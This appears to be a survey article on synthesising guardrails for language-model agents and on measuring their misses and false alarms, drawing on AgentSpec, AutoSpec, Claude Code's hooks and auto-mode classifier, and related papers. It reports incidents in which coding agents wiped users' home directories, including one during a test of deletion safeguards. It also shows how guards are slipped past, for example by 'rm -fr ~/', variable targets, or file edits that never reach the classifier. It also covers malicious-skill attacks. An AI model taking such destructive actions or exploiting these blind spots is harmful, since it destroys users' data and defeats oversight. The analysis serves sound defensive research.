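# Automated synthesis of guardrails for language model agents and the errors they make

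## What an agent guard is and how one can be synthesised

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, receives the result, and chooses again. These actions change files, accounts and machines, sometimes permanently. An agent guard, or guardrail, checks an action that the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it, changes it or refers it to a person. Programmers have mostly written guards by hand or had a second language model check the actions. Guard synthesis is a newer approach, in which a program generates candidate guards, tests them on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, and keeps those that score best.

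### The agent loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of available tools. It responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The last two steps repeat until a response contains no tool request. Because the model only requests actions and ordinary software carries them out, other code can intervene between a request and its execution. A guard runs at that point.

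*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) expresses the same loop in symbols. Given a user instruction *u* and a current state *s*ᵢ, the model picks an action *a*ᵢ = Δ(*u*, *s*ᵢ). The agent then forms its next state from the resulting observation. The recorded sequence of actions and results is a trace. A guard is a function of the trace so far and the proposed action. It needs the trace because some actions are harmful only in combination. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads stored credentials and then calls an outside service. Each step is routine, but the sequence may amount to theft of the credentials.

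A run can continue after a block. In Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### Deleting temporary files, deleting a home directory

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up after building a piece of software on a Mac or Linux machine. The agent might request `rm -rf /tmp/build`, where `rm` deletes, `r` includes everything inside a folder, `f` turns off confirmation, and `/tmp` is where programs keep temporary files. The command `rm -rf ~/` looks similar, but the tilde stands for the user's home directory, which holds their documents and photographs. Agents do confuse the two. Willison (2025) reproduced the command Claude Code used to delete most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which lists three project folders and then the home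 directory.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* contains a small guard against this kind of accident. The guard is a hook, which is code that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in the loop, in this case just before a tool call. It searches the command for the text `rm -rf` and denies the call if that text appears, so it would have saved the Mac. It also denies `rm -rf /tmp/build`, the command in Anthropic's own example. If that folder is disposable, the guard has blocked a safe action, which is a false alarm (a false positive).

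The opposite error is a miss (a false negative), an unsafe action that the guard lets through. For example, `rm -fr ~/` does the same damage as `rm -rf ~/` but doesn't contain the text that the script checks for. Claude Code would still apply its ordinary permission checks to the call, so the miss would not necessarily lead to the directory being deleted. Anthropic offers the script to show how hooks work, and it is not a finished defence.

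A better rule distinguishes between targets. Ma and colleagues build rules from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on an action or its context, and one of their examples reads:

destructive(*e*) ∧ ¬temporary(*e*)

The guard blocks event *e* when the command is destructive and its target is not a temporary file. This rule removes the false alarm on `/tmp/build` and still stops the deletion of the home directory. However, its accuracy depends on how "temporary" is defined when a command has several targets. If the predicate is true when *any* target lies under `/tmp`, the guard misses `rm -rf /tmp/build ~/`. Requiring *all* targets to lie there prevents this miss.

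The text of a command can also mislead a guard. @IT's *AIが「ホームディレクトリ全削除」 重要データ消失で相次ぐ悲劇*, a Japanese news report, relays the software company Docker's account of a case from November 2025. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. It then issued `rm -rf ~` to remove the folder, but the shell, the program that interprets commands, replaced the unquoted tilde with the path of the real home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent testing a script that a developer wanted for cleaning up `/tmp`. The script recognised the home directory as a dangerous target, but the test's own clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the home directory. When a command's target is a variable, the text contains no path for a guard to compare.

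The difficulty is keeping misses and false alarms low at the same time, since a guard can easily avoid all misses by blocking everything or all false alarms by allowing everything.

### Three sources of guards

The oldest way to make a guard is for a person to write its rules. The script above is one example. AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues, is a small language for writing such rules, in which each rule names a triggering event, the predicates to check, and what to do if they hold. Anyone who can read a rule can predict its behaviour. The weakness, according to Ma and colleagues, is that the rules stay fixed while models, tools and prompts change, so a rule that was well adjusted at first produces more misses or false alarms over time. A language model can also draft the rules, as OpenAI's o1 did for Wang and colleagues, but this is still writing rather than search unless a procedure revises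 the drafts in light of their errors.

Learned classifiers are the second source. A trained or prompted model judges whether an action is unsafe, without applying an explicit rule. The "auto mode" of Claude Code works this way for shell commands and other actions that its simpler allow rules do not settle. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a prompted model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking, and then reconsiders whatever it flagged, using written reasoning. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The false-alarm figure comes from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, but the miss figure is rough because it rests on only 52 real incidents. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test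 on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, largely because file edits never reached the classifier.

A person could approve each action instead of a guard, but people can miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor hired by the company slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, although Anthropic was evaluating its own product and the testers worked in a prepared environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The testers also became less attentive as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

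The third source is automated search for a rule program, which is a guard made of explicit rules or code that people can read, run and edit. Ma and colleagues prefer rule programs to classifiers because they argue that a classifier cannot explain why it flagged something. That is somewhat too strong, since Anthropic's classifier returns a reason with each denial, but that reason covers only one decision, whereas an auditor can inspect a rule in advance. The distinction between the two kinds of guard is also not entirely sharp, because a classifier's prompt is text too, and a search can revise it as it would revise code.

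### The five parts of a synthesis method

A synthesis method first needs a *language* in which to write candidate guards. For the deletion example, this could be a handful of predicates ("deletes files", "target is temporary") joined by *and*, *or* and *not*. The language limits what the search can achieve. If no predicate distinguishes a disposable folder from a valuable one, no combination of predicates will either. A general programming language can express more guards, but it gives the search far more candidates to consider and makes the guards harder to read.

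The *generator* produces new candidates, either by making small mechanical edits to an existing rule or by having a language model rewrite it. The method judges these candidates using a *source of correct labels*, which records whether the action in each test case was unsafe. People can supply the labels, and in some settings the environment provides them automatically. Any mistakes in the labels carry over into the guard.

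A *score* then rates each candidate's performance so that the search can compare candidates. Accuracy can be a misleading score, because on a test set of 1,000 safe commands and 10 unsafe ones, a guard that allows everything is right 99% of the time. The last part is the *procedure that picks the next candidate to refine*. It may always take the best one so far, or it may use tree search, which keeps earlier candidates as nodes of a tree and can go back to one that looked worse at first.

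AutoSpec differs in all five respects from *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind. *AutoHarness* synthesises code that rejects illegal moves by an agent playing text games such as chess.

| Part | AutoSpec | AutoHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Logical rules over 16 to 24 predicates per domain | Python functions |
| Generator | Small edits to the current rules, such as adding an exception | A language model that rewrites the code after errors |
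| Labels | People who marked each trace safe or unsafe | The game, which accepts or rejects each move |
| Score | Chiefly F1, a single figure that reflects both misses and false alarms | Share of attempted moves that are legal |
| Next candidate | The best rule set so far | Thompson sampling, a randomised choice that favours high scorers but still tries others |

The row on labels probably matters most when applying a method from one setting to another. A chess program can immediately check whether a move is legal, but no equivalent check exists for shell commands, so someone has to decide whether `/tmp/build` was disposable.

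### Why a search cannot try every rule

In a language with 20 predicates, the simplest kind of rule is a single conjunction in which each predicate is required, negated or absent. These three options per predicate give 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 such rules. Testing them all at one millisecond per rule would take about 40 days, which is slow but feasible. With 16 predicates, there are 43 million rules, and testing them at the same rate would take half a day.

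But useful guards usually need several conjunctions joined by *or*, because an agent can cause the same harm, such as deleting a home directory, in different ways. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of conjunctions over the same 20 predicates, and testing them all at a millisecond each would take about 190 million years. Tests that call a language model or rerun an agent take far longer than a millisecond. If guards are written in Python, the number of possible guards is infinite. Every practical method therefore tests only a tiny fraction of its candidates, and its quality depends on which ones it tests.

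### Older methods behind guard synthesis

One way to choose comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification of what they should do. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a synthesiser proposes a candidate that fits all the constraints collected so far, and a verifier checks it against the specification. If the check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, a case that the candidate gets wrong. The synthesiser adds that case to the constraints and proposes another candidate. In the deletion example, the first candidate might be "block every deletion". The verifier returns `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a false alarm, and the next candidate must allow it.

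A single counterexample refutes many rules at once. Each of the 20 predicates is either true or false of an action, and a conjunction fires on the action only if each predicate is absent from the rule or appears in the form that is true of the action. With two options per predicate, 2²⁰ conjunctions, about a million, fire. If the counterexample is a miss, every conjunction that does not fire on it is wrong, which cuts the candidates from 3.5 billion to a million. A false alarm rules out only the million that do fire, or 0.03% of the total.

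This arithmetic assumes a single conjunction and correct labels. If a guard can have several branches, another branch may catch the missed action, so fewer candidates drop out. A wrong label can eliminate the right rule. AutoSpec adapts the loop by ranking candidates by their score over all the labelled traces instead of eliminating them. Classical CEGIS checks a candidate against a specification for all inputs, but nobody has a complete specification of a safe shell command. Guards are instead checked against a finite set of labelled traces, and one that passes may still fail on the next command. Researchers therefore set aside held-out data, which are test cases that the search never used to generate, score or choose a guard.

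Inductive logic programming, the second ancestor, learns logical rules from examples. Given background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E*⁺ and negative examples *E*⁻, it searches for a hypothesis *H* that, together with *B*, implies every positive example (completeness) and no negative one (consistency). For a guard, *B* records which predicates hold for each command, the unsafe commands are the positives and the safe ones the negatives. On these examples, completeness means no misses and consistency means no false alarms. Solvers can also prefer shorter hypotheses, which gives some protection against rules that merely memorise the examples.

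The third method, runtime verification, starts from a formal specification and needs no examples. An engineer states a property in a logical language, for instance that the agent may not call an outside host after reading a credential file, and an algorithm translates it into a monitor. This monitor needs only two states, "no credentials read yet" and "credentials read", and it reports a violation if an outside call occurs in the second. Wang and colleagues describe AgentSpec as a framework for runtime enforcement, the variant in which the monitor intervenes before the action runs. If the translation is correct, the monitor matches the formula exactly, and any remaining errors lie in the formula or in predicates such as "outside host". For example, a rule that forbids every outside call after a credential read will also block an agent that logs in to a service at the user's request.

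## How misses and false alarms are counted

Every error measure for a guard comes from four counts. Testers run the guard on cases whose correct labels they know and record what it does with each.

| | Unsafe case | Safe case |
|---|---|---|
| Guard flags it | True positive (TP) | False alarm (FP) |
| Guard lets it through | Miss (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

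| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of unsafe cases that the guard lets through |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of safe cases that the guard flags |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of unsafe cases that the guard flags, or 1 − miss rate |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged cases that are unsafe |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |

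F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A guard with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.55.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that look for bugs in source code, defines "FP rate" as the share of a program's warnings that are false. This equals 1 − precision, which can differ greatly from the false-alarm rate.

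### The share of unsafe cases

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe, and its guard has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The guard catches 90 of the unsafe actions. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 safe ones, or 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%. By CheckerBench's definition, its FP rate is about 92%, the share of its flags that are wrong.

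The next table keeps the guard and the number of actions fixed and changes only how many of the actions are unsafe.

| Unsafe actions in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% | 0.90 |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% | 0.94 |

The miss rate uses only the unsafe cases and the false-alarm rate only the safe ones, so neither changes when the mixture does. Precision combines the two groups. If π is the share of unsafe cases, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

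precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is small, the second term in the denominator dominates. F1 contains precision and inherits the problem.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computers and networks for attacks. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system. The example supports his conclusion, since eliminating all ten misses would raise the precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. For half of the flags to be correct without catching anything more, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1% to 0.09%.

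Research data sets usually contain a far larger share of unsafe cases than ordinary work does. Ma and colleagues evaluate AutoSpec on 91 unsafe and 100 safe traces of agents running code, and on 52 unsafe and 48 safe traces of simulated household robots. On the robot traces, a guard that flagged everything would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.68. An F1 of 0.7 on such data is therefore barely better than flagging everything, though it would be impressive on a realistic stream of actions. Readers can calculate precision for any share of unsafe cases from the miss and false-alarm rates, but not from F1 alone.

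The miss and false alarm rates depend on which unsafe and safe cases the testers chose. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier missed 17% of 52 real incidents and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders. Each figure covers one kind of danger, so neither is the classifier's overall miss rate.

### Errors over a long task

An agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task, and the guard can make an error on each. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per action and errors are independent, the guard raises at least one false alarm in about 39% of 50-step tasks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% of 200-step tasks.

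Assuming that false alarms are independent simplifies the arithmetic, but they probably aren't, because a guard that flags a command once is likely to flag similar commands later in the same task. With a per-action false alarm rate of 1%, the guard would interrupt only 1% of tasks if the false alarms fell on every step of a few tasks, and 50% if no task had more than one. The true figure could be anywhere in between, so estimating how often users will notice the guard requires counting interrupted tasks.

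A block does not necessarily end the task, because the agent can try another approach. Anthropic says Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each action had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur in about one in 20,000 tasks of 50 steps. Frequent returns to manual approval would therefore suggest that false alarms are clustered or that the agent is attempting something dangerous.

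Misses also accumulate. If a run contains five unsafe actions, a guard with a 10% miss rate lets at least one through 41% of the time. An attack that needs three unsafe actions in sequence is easier to stop, since blocking any one of them may be enough. If the guard's errors are independent, the chance that all three get through is 0.1%. But if one blind spot covers all three, for instance because they all use a tool that the guard does not check, the chance can be as high as 10%.

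### Actions, traces and runs

A tester has to choose what counts as one case. In the examples so far, each case was an action. Ma and colleagues count traces instead, because a person often notices that a session ended badly without knowing which action caused the problem. They apply their rules to one event at a time and count the trace as flagged if any rule fires on any event.

Counting by trace can record two errors as a success. Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a disposable folder, and then `rm -rf ~/`, which deletes the home directory. A guard that flags only the first command has made one false alarm and one miss. Counted by trace, it has correctly flagged an unsafe trace, even though in real use it would have let the agent delete the home directory.

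A guard is more likely to flag a longer trace by chance. One that flagged each event at random with a probability of 10% would flag 41% of all five-event traces, whether safe or unsafe. Ma and colleagues' code traces average 1.4 events, so a trace there is nearly the same as a single action, but their robot traces average 5.1 events.

A guard can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) tested for this by recording which policy rules were broken in each trace of a web-browsing agent. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the complete policy and asked it directly for a verdict and a list of violations. It labelled 73% to 76% of the traces correctly, depending on the type of attack, but listed on average only 31.5% of the broken rules. It evidently reached many of its correct verdicts without identifying every violation.

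A stricter test gives credit only for the exact set of broken rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to chatbot conversations, each of which breaks about six rules of an accompanying policy. At the easiest of three levels, where every rule stands alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set in 54% of cases. *SafePyramid* also counts the rules that the model wrongly named or left out, and divides by all the rules that either the model or the answer key listed. By this measure, the disagreement for the same answers was only 10.3%. The two figures differ because one wrong rule makes a whole case count as wrong under the stricter test.

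Error rates also depend on which actions are counted. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of an independent stress test, reports 27 true positives, 115 misses, 22 false alarms and 89 true negatives, which is a miss rate of 81.0%. The miss rate was 70.3% when only actions that reached the classifier were counted. The higher figure is more relevant to users, who suffer the damage whether the classifier misjudged an action or never received it, while the lower one is more useful to an engineer improving the classifier.

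Finally, testers can run the agent with the guard switched on and count whole runs. These live runs show what the agent tries after a block, which replaying a trace recorded without the guard cannot show. But their outcomes depend on the agent as well as the guard.

### Attack success rate and task utility

Tests on live runs mostly use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the unsafe behaviour happened. Task utility is how well the agent still completes the user's legitimate task. Both describe results that people care about, but neither measures how often the guard makes errors.

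If *a* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent attempts the unsafe action, and *m* is the guard's miss rate, then as long as the guard does not alter what the agent attempts,

attack success rate ≈ *a* × *m*

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) give a value for *a* in *Defense-as-Skill*. They study malicious skills, where a skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads to help with a task. They kept only attacks that a judge model had confirmed in a trial run, yet just 48% of the attacks in a test set succeeded against an unguarded agent built on the model GLM-5. A guard that missed half of the attempts would lower the attack success rate to 24%. Counting the other 76% of attacks as catches would greatly overstate the guard's catch rate, which is only 50%.

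An attack can fail because the agent refused the malicious instruction, overlooked it or bungled it. To separate some of these cases, Yang and colleagues' judge model records whether the guard, the agent's own refusal or both stopped a failed attack. This is hard in their system because the guard is a set of instructions that the agent reads and applies, so no separate program issues a block that testers could count.

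An attack can also fail after the guard misses it. If the guard lets an agent send a password file to an attacker's server and the server is offline, a judge may record the attack as failed. Yang and colleagues' judge checks for the specific behaviour each attack was meant to cause, so a different harmful action in the same run would not raise the rate either.

Task utility hides errors in a similar way. When a false alarm interrupts a command, the agent may reach the same result by another route, so its utility score does not fall. Agents also fail at tasks for reasons unrelated to guards. On harmless tasks, Yang and colleagues' GLM-5 agent scored 0.815 with no guard and 0.833 with a paragraph of safety advice added to its instructions. The advice is unlikely to have made the agent more competent, and such small differences are probably noise. A utility score is informative only when compared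 with the same agent's score without the guard, and even then the difference gives only a lower limit on the disruption.

Chen and colleagues combine the two concerns in one number, the share of *successfully completed* tasks in which the agent obeyed the policy. But if a guard makes an agent give up on tasks where it would have broken a rule, those tasks drop out of the calculation, and the compliance figure rises even though the agent has completed less work.

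### Where labels come from and how they go wrong

All of these counts are only right if the cases were labelled correctly. Ma and colleagues labelled their traces by hand, and Chen and colleagues had people review the verdict and the list of broken rules for every trace. Hand labels are least reliable where safety depends on what the user wanted. In most of the auto-mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the dangerous step, such as overwriting the history of a shared code repository, but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to it. A labeller who sees only the command cannot tell whether it was safe, because the same command can be safe in one session and unsafe in another.

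Users' answers to approval prompts can label commands as safe or dangerous without extra work, and Ma and colleagues propose using these labels to keep rules up to date. But Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so these labels would mark most dangerous commands as safe.

The way testers find unsafe cases can bias a miss rate even if every label is right. Anthropic's 52 incidents come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

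Model judges are cheaper than people, but people need to check them. Yang and colleagues audited the judge that scored their final tests and agreed with 96% of its verdicts that an attack had succeeded and all of its verdicts that one had failed. For the judge that had originally selected the attacks, the figures were 88% and 100%. All the errors they found overstate attack success, though they warn that a perfect result on a sample does not rule out errors in the rest. The 88% figure also means that roughly one in eight of the attacks in the data set may never have worked, which would explain some of the attacks that failed without a guard.

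Zhang and colleagues decide each label by a majority vote of three models, and experts agreed with over 90% of the labels in a sample. Voting corrects an error that only one model makes, but all three are fairly likely to share some mistakes if they learned from similar text, and those remain in the labels.

When the environment supplies the labels, as the games do for AutoHarness, the labels are as reliable as the environment's code but cover only what that code checks. For example, a legal chess move can still lose the game, and an operating system can report a successful deletion that nobody wanted.

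Label errors do the most damage when unsafe cases are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, suppose a labeller correctly marks all 100 unsafe ones but also marks 0.5% of the safe ones as unsafe. The data now contain about 600 "unsafe" actions, of which 500 are harmless. A perfect guard would let those 500 through and appear to have a miss rate of 83%. A search that rewarded a low miss rate on these labels would favour a guard that reproduced the labeller's mistakes over the perfect one.

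### How much a small test can prove

A guard that misses nothing in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is *m*, it gets through *n* independent unsafe cases without a miss with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 unsafe cases, the result is 5.8%. The approximation 3/*n* gives 6%. Testers can show in this way that a guard's miss rate is below 1% only if it catches every one of at least 299 unsafe cases. If one action in a thousand is unsafe, they would have to collect about 300,000 ordinary actions to find that many, so they usually write unsafe cases themselves or have a model generate them.

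When a test does turn up errors, the estimated error rate needs both a lower and an upper bound. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate them. A miss rate of 17% on Anthropic's 52 incidents corresponds to about nine misses, and the 95% interval runs from 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate of 0.4%, measured on 10,000 calls, has an interval of only 0.3% to 0.5%. False-alarm rates are often the more precise of the two because safe actions are plentiful. CheckerBench, however, has little data on each program's false alarms, since it judges at most ten warnings per program. It requires that no more than 25% of them be false, so a program with two false warnings out of ten passes, although the interval for its true share of false warnings runs from 6% to 51%.

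Even a large sample may reveal little about how a filter handles other material. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates a Wilson upper bound of 0.038% on the false-alarm rate of a filter that raised no false alarms in 10,000 samples. A program generated those samples from templates, and ten thousand variations on a few patterns may contain little more information than the patterns themselves. The bound holds for more samples from the same templates, but the paper concedes that such a test cannot show whether the filter works on material from other sources.

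### Leakage from the search into the final score

The confidence bounds above assume that the guard was fixed before the test. If researchers report the winning candidate's score on the cases the search used to choose it, information has leaked from the test into the guard.

A candidate can catch every unsafe case in a test by luck. If every candidate has a true miss rate of 10%, each has a 0.5% chance of catching all 50 unsafe cases in a test. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, the search evaluated 319 candidates. Among 319 independent candidates with that miss rate, the chance that at least one catches all 50 is 81%. The search would pick that candidate, and the formula for small samples would put its miss rate below 6%, although the true rate is 10%. Candidates in a real search are edits of one another and tend to make the same errors, which weakens the effect without removing it.

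Held-out data avoid this problem if the researchers use them only once, at the end. Looking at the held-out score, adjusting the method and trying again is also leakage, even if no program ever reads the held-out cases.

The way researchers divide the cases limits what the final score can show. Yang and colleagues used 95 of their 206 malicious cases for the search. They held out 52 cases from the same families of risk and 59 from two families that the search never encountered. Those 59 cases are a harder and more informative test. However, all 206 attacks grew out of 15 user tasks, so many of the same tasks almost certainly appear in both the search and the held-out cases, and a guard could benefit from wording that fits those tasks.

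Published counts sometimes allow a reader to check for leakage. Ma and colleagues state that they measured their main results on a held-out split, disjoint from the traces that guided the search. For the household robots, the unrefined rules missed 35 unsafe traces and had a recall of 0.327, which implies that the test set had 52 unsafe traces (17/52 = 0.327). The entire robot data set contains 52 unsafe traces, so the test set must include all of them. The two sets must therefore overlap, unless the search used no unsafe robot traces and so had no misses to learn from.

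## AgentSpec and other rules written without a search

A search takes time and labelled data, so it is worth running only if the resulting guard makes fewer errors than rules that a person or a language model can write directly. AgentSpec, a rule language designed by Wang and colleagues, is a useful baseline because they tested it with rules from both sources. AutoSpec, by Ma and colleagues, starts from rules of this kind that are already in use and repairs them.

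### How an AgentSpec rule works

This rule stops a simulated household robot from pouring liquid on things that water would damage:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger
  pour
check
  !is_into_wettable_object
enforce
  stop
end
```

The trigger is the robot's proposal to pour something. In the check, the exclamation mark means "not", and AgentSpec carries out the response under `enforce` only if every predicate is true. Suppose a user tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Finding, filling and picking up the mug do not activate the rule. When the robot proposes to pour, AgentSpec looks for the target in a list of objects that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop is not on the list, so AgentSpec ends the run before the robot pours.

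A change in the surroundings, such as the start of rain, can also trigger a rule, as can the end of the agent's task. Besides stopping the run, AgentSpec can ask the user for approval, have the language model reconsider its plan, or carry out a fixed action, such as increasing a car's following distance. If the user carelessly approves an action that AgentSpec correctly flagged, the result is a miss.

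AgentSpec has no "or" within a rule, so an author writes a second rule to cover a second route to the same harm. The predicates are ordinary Python functions that can read the user's request and the trace so far, and most of the difficulty is in writing them. The pouring rule lists permitted targets, so if its author forgets the kitchen sink, the robot cannot pour water away, which is a false alarm. If the rule listed forbidden targets instead, a forgotten entry would cause a miss.

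The checks are fast. Evaluating the predicates took about 3 milliseconds for a coding agent, whose runs averaged about 25 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the robot, whose runs averaged about 10 seconds.

### Hand-written rules for code, robots and cars

For code, Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules to cover the 25 categories of danger in RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions. When they gave these instructions to a coding agent, it proposed to run a Python program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs, or 79%. The paper reports "over 90%", and the difference seems to come from two categories in which the rules flagged nothing. Wang and colleagues inspected the 58 programs in these categories and found that the agent had not written the bug it was asked for. Excluding these 58 programs, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. Most of the remaining misses are side-channel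 vulnerabilities, where code leaks a secret indirectly, for example through its running time. The rules flagged 3 of the 25 programs in that category.

Wang and colleagues then acted as the user and reviewed each flagged program. They approved 17% as harmless, including all 24 that the rules had flagged for unpacking stored data in a way that can run hidden code. By their own judgement, the rules were about 83% precise, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

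Without AgentSpec, the robot in the test carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 hand-written rules, it carried out none. The pouring rule alone covers 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, which is the only sign of false alarms in the results.

The driving test used eight scenarios in which a car running the Apollo driving software had broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck. With six rules, the car complied in every run. One rule applies when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, and sets the distances at which the car follows, yields and overtakes. The rules and the scenarios both came from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing driving behaviour, so the perfect result mainly shows that AgentSpec can express rules already known to suit these scenarios. The code and robot results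 have a similar limitation, because the researchers knew the categories of danger when they wrote the rules. None of the three tests shows how well hand-written rules work against a danger that their author did not foresee.

### Rules that o1 wrote from examples

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. Its prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules with their predicate functions. For code and robots, the prompt also contained a tenth of the risky cases, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest. For driving, o1 received the traffic laws but no examples. It wrote each set of rules without seeing how they performed.

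| Agent | Risky examples in the prompt | Rules | Risky cases in the test | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 75 | 25 | 675 | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 25 | 10 | 225 | 95.56% |
| Car | 0 | 6 | 8 | 62.50% |

For the robot, the paper also reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. These labels conflict with the table, whose last column is the recall, so the paper has probably swapped them. A recall of 95.56% corresponds to 215 of the 225 test cases, but no whole number of cases gives 70.96%. If the rules caught 215 dangerous tasks and also flagged 88 safe ones, their precision would be 215/303, or 70.96%.

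With the labels as published, o1's rules miss 29% of dangerous tasks, and few of their flags are wrong. With the labels swapped, the rules miss 4% of dangerous tasks, but 29% of their flags are wrong. Anyone choosing a guard needs to know which is correct, but F1 is 0.81 either way because it is symmetric in precision and recall.

The paper documents both missed dangers and false alarms. A rule against misplacing a lit candle never checked whether the robot was picking up a lit candle, so it missed the danger. Another rule, against heating unsuitable objects on a stove, missed a kettle filled with wine. In the code test, a rule meant to protect system configuration files covered only the files and folders named in the examples. The false alarms came largely from vague instructions. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring,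 so the robot could not water a plant. The hand-written pouring rule avoids this error with one extra predicate.

In the driving test, o1's rules failed in both traffic-light scenarios because they did not specify what the car should do at the light. Its rule for fog and rain limited the car to 30 km/h, but only in the fast lane. To prevent collisions, o1 wrote a rule that stops the car suddenly whenever it detects an obstacle within five metres. This counted as a success because the car no longer broke the law in those scenarios. Wang and colleagues criticise the rule as too crude, but their score does not penalise unnecessary stops, so a search that used the same score would not favour a less crude rule.

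### GPT-5 and two opposite faults

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) reports a similar test with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. After each step, the AIR system checks whether the agent has caused an incident, such as copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and if so instructs the agent to repair the damage. Each rule has a trigger, but its condition is a plain English sentence that the agent itself judges true or false. The errors therefore depend on the agent's judgement as well as the rule's wording.

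GPT-5 received a description of the agent, three sample rules and some examples of risky tasks. Nobody corrected the rules it wrote. Adding up the published counts allows a comparison with rules written by the researchers:

| Agent | Incidents detected with hand-written rules | Incidents detected with GPT-5's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 542 of 567 (96%) | 471 of 557 (85%) |
| Household robot | 143 of 143 (100%) | 143 of 149 (96%) |
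| Web browser | 44 of 47 (94%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |

GPT-5's rules missed 15% of incidents for the code agent, while the hand-written rules missed 4%. The gaps for the other two agents are only about five percentage points and are based on far fewer incidents.

There is less evidence on false alarms. The hand-written rules raised none on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the agent could complete only 8 of the browser tasks. Xiao and colleagues give no false-alarm count for GPT-5's rules.

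They do, however, name two faults in those rules. Some rules are too closely tailored to an example, such as one against putting a metal fork in the microwave, which may miss other hazardous objects. Others are too abstract, such as the condition "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which identifies no particular dangerous action. The authors warn that such wording increases false alarms. The same two faults explain several of o1's errors. Its rule for configuration files was tailored to the files in its examples, and its ban on pouring was too abstract.

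Both faults are likely when a model writes rules only from examples of risky tasks, as o1 and GPT-5 did. The example of a metal fork in a microwave fits a rule about forks, metal or microwaves equally well. A safe example, such as a potato in a microwave, would show that the rule about microwaves is too broad, and a second dangerous one, such as a metal spoon, would show that the rule about forks is too narrow. A search can correct both faults if its labelled cases include safe and unsafe actions.

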